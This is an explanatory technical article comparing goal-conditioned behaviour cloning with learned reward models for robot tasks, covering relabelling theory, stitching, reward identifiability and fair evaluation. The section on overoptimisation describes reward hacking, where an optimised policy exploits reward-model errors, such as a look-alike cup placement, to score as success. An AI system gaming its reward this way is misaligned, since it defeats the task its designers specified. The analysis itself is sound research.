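# Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning versus per-task reward models: how well the resulting policies follow task specifications

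## Two ways to turn a task specification into behaviour

Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning and reward modelling are two machine-learning methods for getting a system to carry out a specified task. In goal-conditioned behaviour cloning, engineers train the system to copy recorded demonstrations, with the goal as one of its inputs. In reward modelling, they train a model to score how well a task is going, then look for behaviour that scores highly. Most examples come from robotics, though engineers also use reward models to train chat assistants. Researchers disagree about which method yields a system that follows the specification, especially when the room, objects or wording differ from those in training.

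### A cup, a sink and some vocabulary

As an example, a person might tell a robot arm at a kitchen counter to put a cup in the sink. The *state* is where the arm, the cup and everything else are at one moment. In practice the robot receives camera images, and many papers use the image in place of the state. An *action* is one command to the motors, such as a small movement of the gripper. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A *trajectory*, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, is the record of states and actions from one full run of the policy. A *reward* is a number assigned to a state or a step, such as 1 when the cup is in the sink and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards along the trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted. *Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error to increase its expected return.

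The *task specification* is the information that defines the system's task. Here it is a sentence, but it could also be a photograph of the finished scene (a goal image), coordinates for the cup (a goal state), a few dozen photographs of cups in sinks, or a person's judgements of the robot's attempts.

Goal images, instructions and sets of examples constrain the outcome to different degrees. A goal image fixes the place of the sponge and the tea towel as well as the cup, even if the task only concerns the cup. Myers, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* that an instruction mostly concerns what should change between the start and the end. A set of examples can be looser still. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to slide a book into any free slot on a shelf,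 using photographs of success in more than one slot. The robot usually took the nearest slot. They argue that a single goal image would have sent the book to the same slot from every starting position.

### Cloning with the goal as an input

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning (GCBC) adds the goal $g$ to the inputs, so the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$.

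To collect demonstrations, a person steers a robot arm by remote control through many kitchen tasks while a computer logs every image and command. Each trajectory then needs a goal, which can come from annotation or *hindsight relabelling*. In annotation, someone watches the recording and writes a goal such as "put the cup in the sink". Hindsight relabelling treats the outcome the trajectory reached as its goal. If the demonstrator was aiming for the sink but dropped the cup on the counter, the recording is still a good demonstration of "cup on the counter". The last frame of the recording can serve directly as a goal image, but a language goal still requires a description of the outcome.

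Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,g)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, g)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of states, actions and goals. The loss falls when the policy gives more probability to the demonstrator's action. It does not depend on whether the cup ends up in the sink. After training, the user supplies a new goal and runs the policy.

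Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) gave an early statement of this recipe in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*. Their loss is the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions, which equals the log-likelihood loss up to constants if the policy is a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction. They also relabelled within each demonstration. If the expert passed through some state on the way to the goal, every earlier step also counts as an expert step towards that state. They state that this assumes the demonstrations are close to the fastest route between any two states on them. A demonstration with an unnecessary detour, such as carrying the cup past the fridge, violates this assumption.

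Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) dropped the expert in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. Their agent starts with an untrained policy and repeatedly attempts a goal, relabels the resulting trajectory with the states it reached as goals, and clones the relabelled trajectory. Every pair of an earlier moment $i$ and a later moment $j$ in a trajectory yields one training example, in which the policy receives the state $s_i$, the goal $s_j$ and the number of steps left, $j - i$, and learns to output the action $a_i$. A trajectory of 50 steps yields 1,225 such examples.

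Ghosh and colleagues justify relabelling differently from Ding and colleagues. They define success as being at the goal when the episode ends, however long it took to get there, so the trip past the fridge does no harm. They trace the relabelling idea to Kaelbling's work in 1993 and to hindsight experience replay in 2017, both of which used it to recompute rewards for reinforcement learning, so hindsight relabelling is not unique to cloning. They insist that their own loop is also a reinforcement learning algorithm, although every update in it is a cloning step.

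*Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) describes a system that accepts language instructions as well as goal images. One encoder for sentences and another for pairs of start and goal images feed a single policy network. The network learns by language-conditioned cloning on 7,000 trajectories with written labels, and by goal-image cloning on those trajectories and a further 47,000 without labels. A separate training objective moves the encoding of a sentence closer to that of the matching image pair, so that what the network learns from unlabelled trajectories also applies to instructions.

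They tested this on a real robot with 15 tasks in three scenes. Plain language-conditioned cloning, which had only the 7,000 labelled trajectories, completed none of them. This result is weak evidence about language as a form of specification, because the baseline had about an eighth of the data, and He and Myers attribute its failure to poor handling of objects. It is also unclear how hard the test was, because He and Myers describe the 15 instructions as a mix of familiar and novel ones, whereas Myers and colleagues call all 15 unseen. A problem in training is more informative. When the researchers drew the contrasting examples for the encoders at random from the whole dataset, the encoders often matched each instruction to images of the same scene, regardless of the task. The researchers had to take up to half of the contrasting examples from the same scene before the codes separated tasks.

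A cloned policy can also take outcomes other than goals as input. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write the same loss with a general outcome in place of $g$. If the outcome is the sum of future reward, the result is a *return-conditioned policy*. The user asks for a high return, and the policy imitates the trajectories that earned one. Unlike GCBC, this variant needs rewards in the data.

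### Learning a reward and then optimising it

A *reward model* is a learned function that scores how well a state, transition or trajectory satisfies a task. An *optimiser*, meaning a reinforcement learning, planning or search procedure, must then turn the scores into behaviour. The person who wants the cup in the sink can supply the data for the reward model in three main forms.

The simplest specification is a set of examples of success. The user photographs cups in the sink, for instance, and a classifier learns to estimate the probability $p(y=1 \mid s)$ that a state counts as success. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability as the reward, which rises towards zero as the probability approaches one. However, reinforcement learning finds states unlike any in the classifier's training data, which the classifier wrongly scores as successes. To correct this, they train the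 classifier with states that the policy visits as negative examples. At intervals, the robot also shows the user the recent state with the highest predicted probability of success, and the user labels it as a success or a failure. On three real tasks (pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and shelving a book), the full method succeeded in all ten trials of each, while the version that trained the classifier once and never updated it succeeded in none.

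Demonstrations will also do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be close to optimal. The trouble is that many rewards fit: as Gammelli and colleagues note, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the demonstrator's included. So each algorithm adds a rule for choosing among them. The maximum-entropy version assumes that demonstrators follow a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its return,

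$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\{r(\tau)\}$$

and fits the reward by maximum likelihood. At each update it works out the best policy for the current reward, compares where that policy goes with where the demonstrator went, and raises the reward of whatever the demonstrator visited more often. That puts a whole reinforcement learning problem inside every training step. Adversarial methods avoid solving it in full by training a discriminator to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, and using its output as the reward while the agent learns to fool it.

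The third form is preference judgements, for tasks that people can recognise and cannot demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of a simulated agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The reward model $\hat r$ predicts the answer from the summed rewards of the clips:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

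If one clip's total reward under $\hat r$ is one point higher than another's, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is about 73%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to reduce the cross-entropy between these predictions and the human choices. The policy trains against the current reward model while people compare new clips from that training and the reward model is refitted to their choices.

### Two differences at once

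The reward models in Singh et al. and Christiano et al. are all *bespoke*. Each serves one task and is trained only on data about that task. The mug classifier, for example, has no input for specifying a different task, such as shelving a book. A *shared* reward model covers many tasks and, like a GCBC policy, takes the specification as an input.

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, built a language-conditioned reward model for simulated houses. A single network takes a command such as "move the cup to the bed" and a view of the room, and returns a reward. They trained it by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on 1,004 tasks with ten demonstrations each. They argued for learning rewards in this setting because, for a command such as "go to the fruit bowl", a fruit-bowl detector is a valid reward in any house, while a policy needs a different route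 in each. Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, learned a shared reward function and a language-conditioned policy together. They also trained a generator to relabel trajectories with new goals, which gives language some of the benefit that goal images get from hindsight relabelling. More recently, *RoboReward* (2026) fine-tuned two vision-language models as general-purpose reward models for robots.

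What the model learns and how tasks share it are thus separate choices:

| | Learns actions | Learns rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **One model per task** | Ordinary behaviour cloning: one policy for the cup, another for the towel | Bespoke reward model: a scorer for cups in sinks, plus an optimiser |
| **One model for many tasks, with the specification as input** | GCBC, language-conditioned cloning and most vision-language-action models (large robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to actions) | Shared reward model: a scorer for any state against any instruction, plus an optimiser |

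In *Bridging Language and Action*, a survey of robot manipulation, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) distinguish language that evaluates states from language that conditions a policy, which is the difference between the two columns. The rows get less attention but matter just as much here.

Comparing GCBC with bespoke reward models means comparing the bottom left cell with the top right, which changes both what is learned (actions or rewards) and how many tasks it is learned from. If GCBC does better on new instructions, learning actions may be the better method, or the policy may just have been trained on dozens of other tasks with the word "cup" in their instructions, while the bespoke model was trained on one task. If the bespoke model does better, rewards may transfer better, or the model may have benefited from fresh data about the test task. The bespoke model also takes no instruction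 as input, so it cannot confuse one instruction with another. The person who chose the success photographs has already interpreted the instruction for it.

Most published comparisons use shared reward models, so they stay within the bottom row and compare learning actions with learning rewards. They are good evidence about that difference but weak evidence about reward models built for a single task. Even in these comparisons, the two systems often differ in their data and their access to the environment, and a fair comparison has to hold both equal.

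### What a new task costs

To give a goal-conditioned behaviour cloning (GCBC) policy a new task, the user types a sentence or supplies a photograph, and the policy can run immediately. Training the policy beforehand takes tens of thousands of recorded trajectories. Checking whether it does the right thing on a new task requires an *out-of-distribution (OOD) test*, which uses instructions, objects, layouts or combinations that the training data did not cover. If the policy fails, the usual repair is to add more demonstrations.

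A per-task reward model needs new data and new optimisation for every task. Singh and colleagues used 80 photographs of success, 25 answers from the user and about 90 minutes of robot practice to teach a robot to push a mug onto a coaster. Draping a cloth took 80 photographs, 50 answers and about four hours of practice. In simulation, Christiano and colleagues needed about an hour of human time to teach a new behaviour such as a backflip. This effort is modest for one task, but it would add up to a heavy load for a household robot with several hundred.

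A shared reward model removes the need to collect new data for each task, but a policy usually still has to be optimised for each one. Fu and colleagues run reinforcement learning afresh in each new house, and they concede that a cloned policy is preferable where time or safety rules that out. Zhou and Small, using instructions, and Ding and colleagues, using goal states, avoid this repeated training by training a shared policy against the shared reward in advance. A new task then requires only one new input, as with GCBC, but the policy itself has to generalise to an instruction or goal for which it was not optimised.

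## What theory says each method learns

With unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, the policy that minimises the loss for goal-conditioned behaviour cloning copies past successes in proportion to how often they occurred. Optimising a correct reward perfectly instead gives a policy that chooses the action most likely to succeed. In theory, the reward method can therefore produce a better policy than behaviour cloning, but it can also produce a worse one because the reward may be wrong.

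### The policy that hindsight relabelling converges to

Fix a state $s$ and a goal $g$, and take every relabelled training example that contains both. Let $p(a \mid s, g)$ be the share of those examples in which the recorded action was $a$. The expected loss for this pair is

$$-\sum_a p(a \mid s, g)\,\log \pi(a \mid s, g)$$

and it is lowest when $\pi$ equals $p$. Bayes' rule turns that share into two more familiar quantities:

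$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\beta(a \mid s)\; p(g \mid s, a)}{\sum_{a'} \beta(a' \mid s)\; p(g \mid s, a')}$$

Here $\beta$ is the *behaviour policy*, which gives how often the people or programs that generated the data took each action in state $s$. The term $p(g \mid s, a)$ is the chance that a recorded trajectory later reached $g$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

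Suppose a task has a single decision, where action A reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.3. Out of 1,000 recorded attempts, 100 use A and 90 of those reach the goal, while 900 use B and 270 of those reach it. Hindsight relabelling attaches this goal to the 360 successes, of which 90 used A. GCBC therefore picks A with probability 0.25 and succeeds 45% of the time ($0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.3$), compared with 36% for the attempts in the data. A policy perfectly optimised for a correct reward would always pick A and succeed 90% of the time.

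The 640 failures do not affect the GCBC result. Relabelling turns each one into a demonstration of the outcome it reached, so another 10,000 failed attempts with B would not change the policy for this goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) treats this as the central limitation of cloning with hindsight relabelling, and proposes that the agent also learn from the mismatch between the goal it pursued and the outcome it reached.

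Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, derive the formula for *outcome-conditioned cloning*, a family that includes both GCBC and return-conditioned policies. They draw each relabelled goal from the rest of the trajectory, with nearer moments more likely, and show that $p(g \mid s, a)$ is then a *Q-value*, the expected discounted reward for being at $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This Q-value is for the behaviour policy, so it depends on what people did after $a$ in the data. If they rarely went on to $g$, the action has a low value, even if $g$ would have been easy to reach from there.

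GCBC thus multiplies each action's past frequency by its past success and normalises. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this never does worse than the behaviour policy $\beta(a \mid s)$. For a single decision, if $q$ is the success probability of an action drawn from the data, the cloned policy succeeds with probability $\mathbb{E}[q^2]/\mathbb{E}[q]$, which exceeds $\mathbb{E}[q]$ by the variance of $q$ divided by its mean. In the example, the variance is 0.0324 and the mean is 0.36, which gives the gain of nine percentage points. The gain is small when the good action is rare, because the variance is then small.

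Annotated goals lead to a different policy. Suppose all 1,000 attempts were aimed at this goal and an annotator labelled them all with it, including the failures. Cloning would then copy the demonstrators, picking A 10% of the time and succeeding 36% of the time. Relabelling does better here only because it drops the failures. But it has its own drawback when the data contain several goals.

### When further rounds of cloning make a policy worse

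In Ghosh and colleagues' loop, the agent clones its own relabelled attempts. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, with exact updates, this always leads to the best policy if the agent only ever pursues one goal. In the example, A is three times as likely as B to succeed, so each round triples the odds of choosing A over B. The odds go from 1:9 to 1:3, 1:1 and then 3:1, and the success rate rises from 36% to 45%, 60% and 75%, approaching 90%.

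With several goals the guarantee disappears. Relabelling ignores which goal the agent was pursuing, so it pools the attempts. Let $\beta(a \mid s, g)$ be the policy that collected data when the agent was told to reach $g$, and let $p(g \mid s)$ be the share of visits to $s$ on which $g$ was the commanded goal. One round of cloning is then equivalent to two steps:

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_g \beta(a \mid s, g)\, p(g \mid s) \qquad\text{then}\qquad \pi(a \mid s, g) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\beta}(s, a, g)$$

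The first step averages together the policies for different goals, which can lose more reward than the second step, the reweighting, gains. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' examples, with one state and two equally common goals, a single round of cloning lowers the reward by about 13% compared with the policies that collected the data.

Another of their examples shows that repeating the update can make the policy worse for some goals. It has one state, three actions and three goals. Only the first action achieves the first goal. The third goal follows from the first action with probability 0.3 and from the third action with probability 0.4, so the third action is the better choice for it. However, every attempt at the first goal adds more uses of the first action to the pool of training data. If the pool contains twice as many uses of the first action as of the third, the weights for the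 third goal are $2 \times 0.3$ against $1 \times 0.4$, and the policy picks the worse action 60% of the time. The next round of data then contains even more uses of the first action. When Eysenbach and colleagues iterated the exact update, the policy for the first goal became optimal, while the policies for the other two ended up worse than at the start. More data or a larger network would not help, since the calculation already assumes perfect learning.

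They expect less damage in larger environments, because attempts at different goals mostly pass through different states and so do not mix. But in a small navigation task with two goals, where the agent was sent to one goal nine times as often as to the other, ordinary cloning learned a near-optimal route to the common goal and a poor one to the rare goal.

Their correction, *normalised* cloning, undoes the averaging. Alongside the usual policy it trains a second one, $\pi_N(a \mid s)$, by plain behaviour cloning without any goal. The ratio of the two is proportional to the Q-value. In the A and B example it is 2.5 for A and 0.83 for B, which recovers the three-to-one difference in success rates. The method then uses this ratio to reweight the earlier policy for the same goal instead of the pooled one:

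$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s, g) \propto \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}\;\beta(a \mid s, g)$$

The remaining difficulty is that the Q-values still describe how the pooled policy would continue. To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues also discard any relabelled trajectory that the policy for its new goal would have produced with a noticeably different probability. If $\epsilon$ is the relative difference allowed and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the final policies fall short of optimal by at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, on a scale where the largest possible return is 1. With a common discount factor of 0.99, that is 19,800 times $\epsilon$, so the bound is informative only if the filter is extremely strict. The main experiments omit the filter, so the proof does not cover the version they tested.

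That version performed about the same as ordinary cloning on Ghosh and colleagues' own benchmark, with a median improvement of 3%. The median improvement was much larger on lopsided data, at 149% when the data contained the best action only 5% of the time and 62% when the researchers restricted the range of goals. The averaging problem is therefore real, but it depends on the data and can go unnoticed on a benchmark with evenly spread actions and goals.

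The repeated loop does not apply to most robot policies, because engineers clone a fixed set of human demonstrations once. That single round still includes one averaging step if the goals come from relabelling. Annotating each demonstration with the goal the demonstrator intended avoids that step, because the policy then imitates only people who were attempting the same task.

### When cloning successes is nearly optimal

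In the A and B example, GCBC falls short because 270 of the successes came from B, which usually fails, and the training data for this goal include only the times it worked. If outcomes were certain, with A always reaching the goal and B never reaching it, every recorded success would have used A, and GCBC would always pick A, however rare it was in the data.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, turn this into a theorem about return-conditioned policies. It also covers a goal-conditioned policy, one goal at a time, if the only reward is 1 for finishing at the goal, because asking for a return of 1 then means asking for success. The theorem has three conditions:

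- The environment is nearly deterministic: in every state, each action has its usual result except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- The data cover the request: from every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the trajectories achieve the return that the user will ask for.
- The request stays consistent: after the agent collects some reward, the user asks for that much less.

If the user asks for the right return, the policy's expected return then falls short of the best possible by at most

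$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 3\right)H^2$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. When $\epsilon$ is zero the policy is optimal, even if only a tiny fraction of the data shows success.

The bound grows quickly once $\epsilon$ is above zero. For a task of 50 steps, with 10% coverage and one surprise in every thousand actions, it allows a loss of 32.5 out of a possible 50. Real losses may be far smaller, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples in which the loss depends on $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ as strongly as the bound implies. Very little randomness is needed if the good behaviour is equally rare. In one example, with numbers filled in, a good action succeeds 99% of the time and makes up 1% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the rest. The two contribute equal numbers of successes, so the cloned policy picks each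 half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, although always picking the good action would succeed 99% of the time.

Conditioning on returns creates a problem that conditioning on goals does not. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and another gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. If a user asks for a return of 1, the policy always chooses the second action, because only that action ever produced a return of 1.

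Coverage can also require a lot of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic environment with four states in which good behaviour appears only in trajectories with very high returns. The data needed to see enough of these trajectories grow as $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task, so a 20-step task needs on the order of ten billion trajectories. *Dynamic programming*, a family of reinforcement learning methods that estimates each state's value from the values of the states that follow it, does not need this much data because it can learn from examples of each individual step without a complete good trajectory.

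Dynamic programming is less reliable in practice than in theory, although it beat both ordinary and return-conditioned cloning on most of the benchmark datasets in the same study, most clearly where the data were very random. On a manipulation benchmark with 25 human demonstrations, a return-conditioned policy did best, but dynamic programming's performance recovered with 5,000 demonstrations from an expert policy on the same task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues regard deterministic dynamics with varied starting positions as a fair description of much of robotics, and good human demonstrations supply the coverage. Engineers usually train GCBC policies under these conditions, so the theory is more favourable to the method in typical use than the counterexamples suggest.

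### Joining pieces of different trajectories

Suppose some recordings show a person moving a cup from a shelf to the counter and others show the cup being moved from the counter to the sink, but none show it going from the shelf to the sink. If a user asks the robot to move a cup from the shelf to the sink, its policy must combine the two movements, which researchers call *stitching*.

The formula for the GCBC policy is undefined here because no trajectory that includes "cup on the shelf" goes on to "cup in the sink". This makes $p(g \mid s, a)$ zero for every action, so the right-hand side is zero divided by zero. The training loss never includes this pair of state and goal, so it does not constrain what the policy does there. Given a reward for a cup in the sink, an optimiser that uses dynamic programming can solve the task from the same recordings. It assigns value to the sink, then to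 the counter because it leads to the sink, and then to the shelf because it leads to the counter.

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes stitching as *combinatorial generalisation*, where the policy has seen the state and the goal, but never together. The paper shows that even infinite data need not contain every such pair. Several demonstrators with different aims can visit the same states as a single memoryless policy would, but differ from it in where they go next from a given state. Earlier analyses, including that of Eysenbach and colleagues, treated the demonstrators and the memoryless policy as interchangeable. The posterior formula still holds, but $p(g \mid s, a)$ must mean how often $g$ follows $s$ and $a$ in the actual recordings, which can be zero even where a memoryless copy of the demonstrators would sometimes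 reach the goal.

In experiments, a policy can appear to stitch trajectories together when it is doing something simpler. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a dataset in which some trajectories led from the start to the top of a walled area and others led from its left side to the goal. One return-conditioned policy did almost as well as dynamic programming. When they added a third group of trajectories that led from the start in a different direction, the same policy failed. It had been following the most common behaviour until it reached a place where the data showed the way to the goal. Ghugare and colleagues found a similar flaw in a standard benchmark, where many of the supposedly unseen state-goal pairs were in the training data.

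Their remedy changes the goals in the training data. For an example with goal $g$, it finds a similar state in a different trajectory and replaces $g$ with a later state from that trajectory. The recording of the cup moving from the shelf to the counter thus becomes a demonstration of the first step towards the sink. This requires a measure of how close states are to each other, which is harder to obtain for camera images than for coordinates. Across ten simulated environments, the change improved performance on unseen pairs by up to a factor of 2.5. Like this remedy, *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) adds a little of what an optimiser does to cloning, but it does so by also giving the policy an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal and maximising that estimate.

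Newer evidence suggests that networks sometimes stitch without such help. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry boxes around a small grid. Some agents used temporal-difference learning, a form of dynamic programming, and others used Monte Carlo methods, which learn values only from the outcomes of whole trajectories. In one test, the agents learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The temporal-difference agent did this almost perfectly with one box but failed completely with four, while the Monte Carlo agents did badly even with one. In another test, the agents learned to move two boxes while a third was already in place, and then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo agents did nearly as well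 as the temporal-difference ones in this test, and larger networks reduced the remaining gap.

This weakens the claim that only dynamic programming can stitch. But it is indirect evidence about GCBC, because all of these agents chose actions using learned values, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues did not test a separately trained policy.

### What demonstrations reveal about a reward

The 90% success rate in the A and B example assumed a correct reward. Demonstrations cannot fully identify one, and the constant zero reward from the previous section is only the crudest of the alternatives that fit. A more useful example is *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

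$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If $\Phi$ is 5 when the gripper holds the cup and 0 otherwise, the new reward adds a bonus for picking the cup up and a matching penalty for letting it go. Along a trajectory, each intermediate $\Phi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounting makes the two cancel, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left over an infinite run. No action can change the starting state $s_0$, so the ranking of policies and the best behaviour are the same under $R$ and $R'$. Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999. No number of demonstrations is therefore enough to distinguish the two rewards.

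*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much else about the reward remains undetermined with each type of data. Demonstrators who always take a best action reveal only which actions are best, and almost nothing about states they never visit. Demonstrators who make worse mistakes less often reveal more, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how bad it is. Preference judgements can reveal more still. They would determine the reward for every transition that can occur if there were unlimited comparisons between clips of any length and people erred exactly as Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes, but real judgements meet neither condition.

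Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the optimiser works in the same environment as the demonstrators, because the rewards that fit the data mostly lead to the same best policy.

### Re-optimising a reward in a changed environment

A reward should be most useful when the environment changes. Suppose engineers replace the robot's gripper, and action A now reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and action B with probability 0.8. The cup still belongs in the sink, so the old reward is still correct, and an optimiser that practises with the new gripper will switch to B and succeed 80% of the time. The GCBC policy still picks A a quarter of the time and succeeds 62.5% of the time. Its action probabilities contain $p(g \mid s, a)$, which depends on the old gripper, and it has no separate record of the goal that an engineer could optimise again. Repairing it requires new demonstrations or new relabelled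 practice. The reward optimiser also needs either practice in the changed environment or an accurate model of it.

This advantage depends on having learned the right reward, and rewards that fit the same demonstrations can differ once the dynamics change. Suppose a cup that the robot drops lands upright half the time and otherwise on its side. One reward gives 1 for either result, and another gives 2 for upright and 0 for on its side. Both average 1, so they fit the same demonstrations. On a wet counter, where the cup lands upright only 10% of the time, the first still averages 1 but the second averages 0.2. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version: if the results of an action in some state have changed, then for any value, some reward that fits the original data has that expected value for that state and action. Potential-based shaping doesn't cause this problem, because it preserves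 the best policy in every environment. This particular ambiguity arises only if the reward can depend on the state an action leads to, rather than just on the current state and action.

A learned reward can also be uninformative away from the demonstrations. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward from four demonstrations of an agent moving to the centre of a flat area. A useful reward would rise towards the centre from every direction, but the learned reward was high only near the four demonstrated paths, because the method separates the expert's behaviour from everything else. This reward is adequate for imitating the expert but gives no guidance to an agent that starts elsewhere.

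BC-IRL instead trains a policy on the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. Because the policy explores while it trains, the reward also has to be useful away from the demonstrated paths. In the harder tests with new starting points and goals, Szot and colleagues report a success rate more than twice that of earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods and of policies trained by behaviour cloning. This supports the case that rewards are more reusable than policies, but it also means that rewards learned by standard inverse reinforcement learning can lose that advantage.

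### Why optimisation finds the reward model's errors

Write a reward model's score for a behaviour as its true reward plus an error:

$$\hat r = r + e$$

The optimiser looks for the behaviour with the highest $\hat r$, and a behaviour can score highly because $r$ is high or because the error $e$ is. The search therefore favours positive errors, even if the errors average zero. If ten behaviours are equally good and their errors are independent draws from a bell curve, the best score will overstate the true value by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 behaviours, the average overstatement rises to about 3.2 standard deviations. A stronger optimiser compares more behaviours, so the same reward model becomes less reliable as the search improves.

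A reward model's errors are also larger where its training data are sparse, and optimisation can push the policy into those regions, as Singh and colleagues found with their success classifier. *Overoptimisation* occurs when the score keeps rising while true success falls. Researchers have also measured it directly in learned reward models.

Now add a third action to the example. Action C never appears in the data. It always produces a look-alike of the goal, such as a cup on a tray in front of the sink that appears from the camera's position to be inside it, and the reward model scores this as full success. The expected scores are 0.9 for A, 0.3 for B and 1 for C:

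| | Probability of each action | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the data | A 10%, B 90% | 36% |
| GCBC | A 25%, B 75% | 45% |
| Correct reward, perfect optimiser | A 100% | 90% |
| Reward model fooled by C, perfect optimiser | C 100% | 0% |

The optimiser picks C and never succeeds. The reward model may have been right about every attempt in the data, in which case a test on held-out recordings would not have revealed the error. GCBC still succeeds 45% of the time because its formula multiplies by $\beta(C \mid s)$, which is zero, so it never picks C. Staying close to the data protects GCBC from this error but also keeps it from reaching 90%.

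That protection covers only behaviour that nobody recorded. If some recordings did contain C, and the goals were images from the same camera, relabelling would treat the look-alike as the real goal and GCBC would learn to produce it.

An engineer can also choose something in between. Eysenbach and colleagues note that GCBC closely resembles an older family of methods, most of which weight past actions by an exponential of their value instead of the value itself. If the weight in the example is $\beta(a \mid s)\exp(10\,\hat q)$, where $\hat q$ is the reward model's expected score, the policy picks A about 98% of the time and succeeds about 89% of the time. It never picks C, because C's past frequency is still zero. The example is therefore stronger evidence against unrestricted optimisation than against reward models. With real data, it is harder to restrict a policy to past actions, because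 a network may give some probability to actions it has never seen. A strict limit also rules out new behaviour that would have worked.

### Goals that the data do not contain

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out errors from finite data and imperfect networks. This omission matters a lot for a policy that has to follow unfamiliar specifications. If nobody ever recorded the instruction "put the cup in the dishwasher", the posterior formula has nothing to condition on. The GCBC policy's behaviour then depends on how its network relates the new sentence to those it was trained on, which the loss does not determine. A shared reward model has the same gap because it also takes the sentence as an input. A bespoke model partly closes this gap with examples of the new task, but it still has to score states unlike any in those examples.

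Szot and colleagues, like Fu and colleagues, argue that a reward may carry over to new settings better than a policy. A related argument is that checking an outcome is easier to learn than producing it, and research on language models offers some evidence on this. Neither argument follows from the theorems, which assume ideal data and an ideal class of functions. Experiments are needed to determine which network generalises better to a new specification, and the answer may change with network size, as it did for Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agents.

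## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Suppose a goal-conditioned policy and a policy trained with a reward model are each asked to make the same kitchen robot put a cup in the sink. Comparing their success rates is fair only if both systems had equally good data, the same amount of practice in the test kitchen and pretrained networks of the same size. Even then, a success rate doesn't show why a system failed, or whether the instruction contributed to its successes.

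### Data, practice and computing power

The choice of training data can decide the result. In theory, cloning works best on good demonstrations, while an optimiser that uses dynamic programming can also learn from random interaction. Demonstrations alone contain few failures for a reward model to learn from, and random interaction contains little behaviour worth copying. Experimenters should therefore train both systems on the same trajectories and repeat the comparison with more than one kind of data.

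Labels complicate this, because success photographs and preference judgements take human time that hindsight relabelling does not. One solution is to give each method the same budget and let it be used in any way. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed such limits for a contest to train agents on loosely defined tasks in the video game Minecraft, provisionally $100 of computing and five hours of human feedback per task. Label quality matters too. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes a later dataset from the contest in which 95% of the demonstrations count as successes, but the only criterion is that the player ended the episode by hand instead of dying or running out of time.

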